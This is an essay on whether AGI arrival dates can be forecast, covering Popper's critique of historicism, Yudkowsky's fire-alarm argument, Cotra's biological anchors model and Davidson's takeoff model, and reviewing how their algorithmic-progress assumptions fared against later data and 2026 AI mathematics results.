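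As with AI's own missed deadlines, a low success rate is a reason to widen the range of forecast dates, not just move it later. When the events in the expert forecasts happened, the predicted dates were wrong by ten years on average. This average excludes the events that never happened.

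## Whether the date of a discovery can be predicted

Forecasters can extend trends in population and transistor counts because these change gradually, but AGI probably also requires ideas that nobody has had yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no method can predict such ideas. If their timing cannot be predicted either, practice will not make long-range AGI forecasts reliable.

### Popper's argument

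Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out the future. One example was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps that Popper gave in his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
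2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicists aim to produce such a theory, so historicism fails.

Knowledge clearly influences history. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not account for farming methods that had yet to be invented. AGI would be an even clearer example of knowledge influencing history, because it could speed up further discoveries.

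The claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge needs more support. Popper's reason was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, they already had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery.

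Popper found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. In 1982 he published what he did consider a proof, a longer argument that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results.

### What the argument rules out

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's conclusion is true only by definition, because if "future knowledge" means things that people don't know yet, then nobody knows them yet. The article compares this to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reasoning doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably shape the future, but says that this is a guess from past experience and that logic alone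 can't establish it.

Even if Popper was right, his argument only rules out stating the content of a discovery in advance. Anyone who can write out the proof of a theorem today has already proved it. But a forecaster can say that somebody will probably prove the theorem within thirty years without knowing how. According to Mises Wire, people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. A timeline forecast needs an event, a date and a probability, and the forecaster can give all three without making the discovery first.

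*Can we predict the future course of history?* notes that Popper claimed only that nobody can predict history insofar as new knowledge shapes it. He accepted conditional predictions that one thing will happen if another does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought astronomers could predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same movements. AI development is neither isolated nor repetitive, since it depends on investment, chip supplies and government policy. This is a good reason to state the conditions of an AGI forecast, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

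His distinction between laws and trends raises a more practical problem for engineering-based forecasts. A scientific law always holds, whereas a trend can end when the conditions behind it change, so a forecaster who extends a trend needs some idea of what keeps it going. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They judge that Moore's law does well on this test because it seems to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

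Forecasts can also change what they predict. McDonough argues that Marx helped prevent the revolution he expected, because capitalists could read his books and fix the problems he described. Similarly, a convincing forecast of AGI by 2030 could attract investors, who would bring the date forward, or alarm governments, which might delay it.

### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish two ways AI might arrive. One is "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money. The other is insight, an unexpected idea that makes new progress possible.

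People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. Project managers often estimate project lengths well when they aren't directly involved in the work. Even video games, which involve a lot of creative work, usually come out reasonably close to the announced date. Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law perhaps the ultimate example of grind, because the efforts of many engineers in many fields average out to steady growth.

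It is much harder to predict when someone will have an insight than how long routine work will take. "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To", a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone would estimate when somebody will prove it, and noted that mathematicians rarely try. The only clue they offered was the conjecture's age, which suggested that a proof probably wasn't imminent.

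Armstrong and Sotala thought the arrival of AGI might be even harder to date than a mathematical proof. Mathematicians at least know exactly what they have to prove, but nobody knows which insights AGI needs, or whether it needs any. The forecast would be easier if any of several insights could lead to AGI, because researchers would only have to find one, but Armstrong and Sotala said that a forecaster would need good grounds to assume this.

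A forecast based on grind therefore has to show that grind is enough. Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters skip this step and assume that AI will arrive when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. The main exception they name is whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer. They think the case for grind is convincing there.

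### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Popper's argument is about what anyone could know in principle, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues from history that even the people closest to a discovery often misjudge how near it is. His essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) takes its title from a 1968 experiment in which a room filled with smoke. Students who were alone usually reported it, but most groups of three did nothing, apparently because each person saw the others staying calm. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argues that no event before AGI itself will make it acceptable in the same way to prepare for AGI, because people will always be able to dispute what the latest advance means.

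He supports this with cases from aviation and nuclear physics, which hold up to varying degrees.

Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. But Wright made the remark after a discouraging season of glider tests. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes, and learned much about what had gone wrong.

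Yudkowsky writes that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. In the physicist Leo Szilard's slightly different recollection, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what that meant, said ten per cent. A 10% forecast is not a serious mistake just because the event happens, and Fermi changed his mind as new experiments came in. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits he has no citation, so this claim shouldn't count for much.

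The Rutherford example is the weakest. Yudkowsky says that Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atomic fission as "moonshine" in 1933, but nobody discovered fission until 1938. Rutherford meant getting power by bombarding atoms with particles, as physicists did at the time, and he was right that this method used more energy than it released. Szilard read a report of Rutherford's speech and soon thought of the chain reaction, which Rutherford had not considered.

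These three cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how often builders are wrong, but they show that an expert's view can be out of date within months. That supports another of his arguments, that progress depends on the people who know the most, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Fermi knew what was coming well before his reactor started in 1942, but the work was secret, and most people learned about atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima.

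Yudkowsky also thinks researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with current tools. In 2017, he guessed one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier. Frontier AI research will always feel difficult, however close AGI is, because researchers move on to harder problems as soon as the old ones become easy.

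At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one chose a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another chose a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best Winograd score rose to about 70% within months, but systems didn't pass 80% until 2019, so the second prediction seems to have been right. Yudkowsky emphasized that the two researchers answered hesitantly, after confidently agreeing that AGI was decades away.

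Yudkowsky's argument applies equally to confident forecasts that AGI is near, because he doubts that anyone can reliably time a major development more than a year or two ahead. When he wrote the essay, most prominent researchers gave distant dates, and he was mainly criticising them. Several leaders of AI companies now expect AGI within about three years. They may know more than outsiders, but Herbert Simon was also close to the research when he wrongly predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years.

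A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that being surprised by a discovery doesn't mean that the forecast was bad. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The average wait is 20 rolls, however many rolls have already failed. Just before the winning roll, the correct estimate is still 20 more. The chance of success within n rolls is

1 − (19/20)ⁿ

If you roll a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up, about one time in ten it takes no more than two rolls, and about one time in ten it takes more than 44. Even someone who knows the odds perfectly can't predict the number of rolls more precisely than that. If discoveries work in a similar way, a good forecaster will look unprepared right up to the moment of discovery, and the only way to tell that they are good is to check many of their forecasts.

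### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

Mathematics is a useful test of these arguments because the events are clear and the outcomes of some recent forecasts are now known. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, volunteers reported in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several independent programs had accepted the proof and that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check that also found no errors.

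Forecasters had given dates or probabilities for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of which is the Riemann hypothesis. Todd reports the median forecast from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and his own forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

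| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helps to | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves such a problem | 7% by December 2027 |

LEAP's question is the easiest of these to resolve, because Claude clearly gave substantial help. Whether "AI solved" the Riemann hypothesis is more debatable, since Alpöge guided the work.

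Todd's forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1, and he calls it "woefully off". The other two forecasts are harder to judge because they include no probability for 2026. If the chance is the same every year, a median 30 years away implies about 2.3% a year, or nearly 5% by the end of 2026. LEAP's 60% over about 15 years implies about 6% a year. Even 81%, which a quarter of LEAP's experts exceeded, implies only about 10% a year.

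All of these groups considered a proof in 2026 unlikely but possible. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, that alone isn't enough to discredit them. But OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize Problem, in September 2026, and AI had been scoring higher on difficult mathematics tests than most forecasters expected. These surprises probably share a cause, so they aren't fully separate failures, but together they suggest forecasters had underestimated how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

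A simple base rate would not have done much better. In 2012, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 153 years. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success from the number of years without it, gives

14/(153 + 14 + 1) = 8%

for a proof within the next 14 years. Davidson's figure for well-known conjectures, about 1 in 170 each year, also gives 8%. Armstrong and Sotala were therefore reasonable to think that a proof wasn't imminent. The base rates provided a probability for an insight that nobody could describe, which is what Popper's argument leaves room for, but they didn't include any information about AI.

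Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, expected faster progress. In July 2025 he predicted that AI would succeed with major open problems, and Todd names him as one of the few who did. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A single correct forecast can't show whether Schmidt had better reasons than everyone else or was lucky.

Todd explained that his forecast was wrong partly because he had not expected AI to master a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers so quickly. He had also expected a larger gap between solving those problems and having original insights. A forecaster who expected fast progress on known problems, and thought the same abilities would carry over to unsolved ones, would probably have given an earlier date. There was a good argument for expecting this in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can make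 a huge number of attempts, in training or on a new problem, without a person marking them all.

### Insight or scaled-up effort

The proof surprised almost everyone, as Armstrong and Sotala's view of insight would suggest. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding it with his expertise. During that time, he and his colleagues knew things about the likely date that public forecasters didn't, which fits Yudkowsky's argument about who knows the most.

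But the proof may also show that enough effort can replace insight, or produce it. The Lean version has about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Torres says written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. If a very large search solved a problem that had resisted insight for 167 years, someone who predicted the growth of computing power and AI ability might also have predicted roughly when it would be solved.

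The length of the proof is weak evidence for this, though. Alpöge's code builds directly only on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean, so it has to include proofs of any other published results it uses. A number theorist quoted by Quanta said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Much of the 17 million lines may therefore be known mathematics rewritten in Lean, and the new idea may be fairly short.

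Alpöge's description sounds like insight. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he moved the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But Claude is the product of a great deal of engineering and computing power. If larger training runs produce models that have good ideas more often, then insight depends partly on engineering and computing power, and its rate may follow a trend even though nobody can predict the next idea.

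Nobody can yet say how much of the proof is new. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove outright. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to extract the main ideas.

Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to AGI. Riemann stated his hypothesis precisely in 1859, and a program can now confirm a proof within a day. But nobody has stated precisely what AGI requires, and AI researchers often have to run expensive experiments to test an idea. In Epoch AI's test, for example, no model that had to invent a training method came close to matching the method people had found. Scaled-up effort may succeed later in AI research than it did in mathematics, or AI research may need a different kind of insight.

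### Predicting a rate instead of a date

OpenAI's results from October 2026 show how discoveries can be predictable as a group even when each one is not. The company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems. Torres notes that most of the results came from a single prompt each, without the months of guidance that the Riemann hypothesis needed.

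The model therefore made progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. If OpenAI gave the same model another 1,000 problems of similar difficulty, and the results were independent of one another, the expected number of successes would be 93, and the actual number would fall between about 75 and 111 in 95% of cases. A forecaster could predict the total fairly well, but for any particular problem they could only say that the chance of success was 9.3%.

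This calculation requires already knowing the rate for that model and that kind of problem. Before October, a forecaster would have had to guess the rate, and an error would have affected the forecast for all 4,000 problems. The rate is also little help in predicting how the next model will do, or how any model will do on much harder problems.

AGI is a single event, but it could become more predictable if it depends on many separate discoveries. Suppose researchers must make n discoveries one after another, and each takes an average of m years, with the same chance of success at every moment. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is also m years for each discovery. For the whole series, the average is nm years and the standard deviation is m√n, so

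spread ÷ average wait = 1/√n

If the average total wait is 20 years, the spread shrinks as the number of discoveries grows:

| Discoveries needed | Average time for each | Spread in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 4 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 25 | 10 months | 4 years |
| 100 | 2.4 months | 2 years |

Progress that depends on a hundred small insights in a row can look almost as steady as progress that depends on routine work, while a single large insight could come next year or in fifty years. Moore's law is probably so regular partly because it depends on many small improvements.

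Nobody knows how many discoveries are left before AGI, and Yudkowsky expects this to remain true after each new breakthrough. If each discovery takes a year on average and between 5 and 25 remain, the average wait could be anywhere from 5 to 25 years. Averaging over the discoveries doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The time needed for each discovery can also change, as it did in mathematics when AI began to do the work.

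## Forecasts from computing power

Nobody knows how many discoveries AGI still needs, so some forecasters instead estimate how much computation would be enough to train it. They then project how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, and their forecast is the first year when developers can afford enough.

Early forecasts based on computing power compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, which is far more than it takes to run one. Her report, often called "Bio Anchors", gave a median date of about 2050 and became one of the most influential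 timeline forecasts of the early 2020s.

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which Epoch AI's guide to the report describes as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, so it isn't quite the same as AGI, though later writers often equate the two.

### From brains to an amount of computation

Cotra measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. She used six comparisons with biology, which she calls anchors, to estimate how many FLOP training a transformative system would take with 2020 algorithms.

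The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. Cotra estimates that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that people take about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, for a total of about 10²⁴ FLOP. She raises this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take about 100 human lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play.

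The highest anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since neurons first evolved. Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that a typical one did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, at about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, this gives

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Three more anchors start from the speed of the brain but take the amount of training from experience with artificial neural networks:

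training computation = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra assumes that a transformative model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the brain's rate. A "second" here is the time in which the model takes in as much as a person does in one second. The model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Larger models need more training examples, and a model of this size would need about 10¹³.

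The length of each example was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It depends on how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, a second may be enough. For learning to master new skills, it could be months or years. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for short examples (up to about 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to about 32 years). A typical medium example lasts about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, or nearly nine hours, so

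10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10³³ FLOP

Cotra's own median for medium examples is about ten times higher, probably because she combined wide ranges instead of multiplying their middle values.

The last anchor keeps the long examples but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

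She then weighted each anchor by her probability that it roughly matches the smallest amount of computation that would work. The medians in this table come from Epoch AI's guide and the weights from Cotra's report.

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short examples | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium examples | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
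| Neural network, long examples | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | Not estimated | 10% |

Cotra also ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used, and reduced the probability that amounts they could easily afford would be enough for transformative AI. AlphaStar's training cost only about $1 million. If that much computation, or even a few hundred times as much, had been enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI by 2020.

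### From an amount of computation to a date

The date also depends on how quickly developers can close the gap. Epoch AI describes three trends that Cotra projected from 2025:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, though this eventually levels off.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

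Multiplying the yearly gains gives the growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms:

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5 times per year

The time needed to close the gap is then

years = log₁₀(required ÷ available) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion, which would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The anchor with medium examples needs nearly 100 million times as much. At a growth rate of 2.5 times per year, closing that gap takes 20 years, which gives a date of 2045.

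The full model gives later dates, partly because spending grows more slowly once it reaches its cap. Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated the chance that transformative AI would be affordable at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Developers might build the system later than the forecast date for affording the training run, because they lack suitable data or because governments intervene. They might build it earlier if they find a cheaper method. Cotra guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out around 2050.

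By 2022 she had shifted her own forecast earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, according to Convergence Analysis's review of timeline forecasts.

### Davidson's model of AI that speeds up research

The trends in Cotra's forecast don't change when AI begins to help with AI research. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a model by Tom Davidson that adds this feedback. Davidson had earlier estimated the chance of AGI from how many years people had tried and failed to build it. In the 2023 model, he defines AGI as AI that could perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

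His measure of progress is the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

As AI improves, it automates more of the work of designing algorithms and chips, which makes both improve faster. AI also makes the economy grow, so developers can spend more. The next training run is therefore larger, and the AI it produces automates even more of the work.

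Davidson mainly wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible. A simple calculation without any help from AI gives

4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 per year = 8 years

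Modeling investment and bottlenecks more carefully raised this to about 12 years, and adding AI's help with research and growth cut it to about 5. Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The median was about 3 years, and 80% of results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors, although both used the same estimates of the computation required. AI's help with research doesn't explain the whole difference, because Davidson also allowed for larger training budgets and for developers improving a model's performance by giving it more computation when it runs.

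Davidson lists several simplifications in his model. It counts algorithms and computing power as inputs to AI but not data, and it ignores delays between developing a system and using it. Like Cotra, he also assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to build AGI with the ideas of 2020.

### The error in algorithmic progress

By 2025, forecasters could compare some of these inputs with measurements. John Crox did so for Davidson's model, using data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, applies the results to Cotra's report as well in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

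Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times per year, but it grew about 10.7 times per year. The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 calculated above, probably because Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast before 2025. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate. They didn't allow for longer training runs, a smaller error that also made their forecast of growth too low.

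Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% per year, but Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%, which means that efficiency triples each year.

Cotra's estimate relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best system of 2019 needed about 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

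Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI. Researchers had worked directly on image recognition, a narrow problem with a clear score, but nobody could work directly on the efficiency of a system that didn't exist yet, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. She wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and expected many readers to choose a different number.

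Her adjustment explains only part of the error. A halving time of 16 months means an improvement of 1.7 times per year, so even the unadjusted figure would have been far below 3. The larger problem was the choice of task. Alexander cites later research that found the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, and most simple improvements had already been made. Researchers at the frontier had much more room for improvement.

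The newer figure is also an estimate. Researchers can count the chips in a data centre, but to measure algorithmic progress they have to estimate how much computation an old method would have needed to match a new one. If the result depends so heavily on the task, 3 times per year may be wrong for the tasks that matter most for AGI.

### What the error does to the date

Suppose the best AI of 2020 was trained with twelve orders of magnitude less computing power than AGI needs, which is about the gap between GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and the anchor with medium examples. Closing that gap would take 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor) years.

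Alexander's figures also make it possible to correct one input at a time. Dividing out the algorithmic gains leaves physical computation growing by a factor of 2.8 per year in the original forecasts (3.6 ÷ 1.3) and 3.6 per year in Epoch AI's data (10.7 ÷ 3.0).

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4.7 times | 18 |
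| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

The gap would close in about 2042 with the original forecasts and in about 2032 with the corrected ones. Correcting the forecast of algorithmic progress alone accounts for nearly all of the difference. The yearly error of a factor of three compounds, so after ten years the original forecasts would be too low by a factor of more than 50,000.

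Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. However, the faster growth rates alone moved the model's date only from about 2040, under its original settings, to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which suggested that full automation was closer than Davidson had thought.

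With both changes, the central forecast was late 2028, and the average over a range of scenarios was 2030. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. About half of the shift from 2040 therefore comes from measured trends, and the other half depends on a judgement about what AI could do in 2024. In his most aggressive scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, which now looks wrong.

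### Yudkowsky on the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method because he saw no reason why the computation done by brains or by evolution should indicate how much an artificial system needs. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aviation. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but people could by 1920 because they had learned how, not because they had more of some measured input.

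Yudkowsky also distrusted the method because earlier estimates based on biology had failed. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review of the dispute, retells it as a dialogue in which Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another such estimate putting AGI 30 years away. Cotra's side replies that her method would also have given a date around 2050 if someone had used it years earlier. This answers the charge that the forecast is always 30 years away, but a date that stays the same can still be wrong.

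Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a different defence in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that Yudkowsky mostly criticised assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed. She used brains to estimate a plausible amount of computation and allowed for algorithms to improve, but didn't claim, for example, that developers would copy the brain or repeat evolution.

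Alexander replies that the strangest anchors hardly affect the median. If you keep only the anchor based on the human brain with examples lasting hours or days, the model gives nearly the same date. Cotra gives that anchor a weight of 30%, with 35% on possibilities that need less computing power and 35% on ones that need more, so the median falls in the middle of it. The other anchors still affect the range of dates. Without the human lifetime anchor and the one with short examples, for instance, the model would give a much smaller chance of transformative AI by 2035.

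Alexander understates how much the length of the examples matters compared with algorithmic progress. At a growth rate of 3.6 times per year, each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years. The anchors with short and long examples are five orders of magnitude apart, or nine years, almost as much as the ten-year difference that came from the wrong growth rate.

He also argues that METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete have ruled out the short anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes. But Cotra's anchor is about the length of the training examples. A model trained on short examples might still learn to do long tasks, and Cotra gave this possibility a weight of 20%.

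Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has mostly come, as Cotra expected, from more computation and steadily better algorithms rather than from new methods. The main exception was in about 2024, when developers began to improve results by letting models compute for longer before answering. He considers this too small to be the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Others could reasonably disagree, and the framework provides no way to settle the question, because Davidson counts every improvement in algorithms as more effective compute, and almost any new method would fit that description after the fact.

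Alexander still thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050. Yudkowsky argued that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers, with decades to look, would find better ones. His argument is a good reason to treat a date based on current methods as too late. But it supports an earlier date in either case, so it gives little help in choosing between 2030 and 2040.

### Results that depend on one or two inputs

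The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's long report rested mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually have enough for almost any method, even simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The anchors then affect only how long that takes.

Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, for example that no meteor will hit the Earth first, and that a model is still useful if it shows what follows from them. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption won't matter much.

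But nostalgebraist had also noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition, and this turned out to be the most important weakness in Cotra's report. Alexander concludes that nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Cotra examines the computation needed for each anchor in great detail, but in the example above, changing a single number that she had spent little time on moved the date by about nine years.

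Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Cotra's model was overconfident. It gave a range for the computation required but used fixed values for important trends, such as how quickly prices fall and algorithms improve. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

Using one fixed value for an uncertain growth rate can hide how uncertain the forecast date is, as the gap of twelve orders of magnitude shows. Suppose that physical computation grows 2.8 times per year from 2020, and that a forecaster thinks algorithmic gains of 1.3, 2 and 3 times per year are equally likely. The gap then closes in about 2042, 2036 or 2033, respectively, so the forecaster should give a one-in-three chance to a date in the early 2030s. Someone who enters only 1.3 gets 2042 and no indication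 that 2033 is possible.

Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast along with her best guess, and a spreadsheet in which readers could change the inputs. According to Alexander, her best guess still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Davidson went further by drawing many inputs at random, but his median was still 2043. Replacing a fixed value with a range helps only if the range includes the true value, and a forecaster who hasn't studied a trend may not know how wide to make the range.

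### Whether the model gives a date or a limit

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms of Bio Anchors but still considered it very useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that Bio Anchors is meant to set limits on when AGI could arrive.

According to Epoch AI, the forecasting model could provide a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build it. If that method would work by the 2050s, any cleverer method would make the date earlier. On this reading, AGI arriving in 2030 wouldn't contradict the report.

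The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the computation required. Cotra gave a 10% chance that none of her anchors would be enough, and assumed that in that case transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century. Delays could also push its arrival past the year when the computation becomes affordable. Karnofsky evidently didn't treat 2052 as a latest date, because in 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and only a two-in-three chance by 2100.

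A limit is still useful for arguing that transformative AI this century is not absurd, which was one of the main disputes in 2020, but it helps little in choosing between dates. Many readers did use the median as a date, and for that purpose the choice of algorithmic growth rate matters a great deal.

### What corrected inputs can show

Alexander finds this history encouraging because, he argues, Cotra's model would have produced something like today's forecasts six years early if she had used the right growth rates. He also points out that the error made her date too late. AGI can arrive sooner than an uncertain forecast suggests, but people who dismissed the report because forecasts are uncertain had assumed they could therefore expect a distant date.

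The comparison shows that Cotra chose useful things to measure and predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well. But it can't show that the corrected model is right about AGI, because Crox and Alexander corrected the inputs after seeing what had happened, and there is no actual AGI date to compare the result with. Alexander's test is that 2030 "matches the current vibes", meaning it agrees with what many forecasters now believe, so if they are wrong, the corrected model is too.

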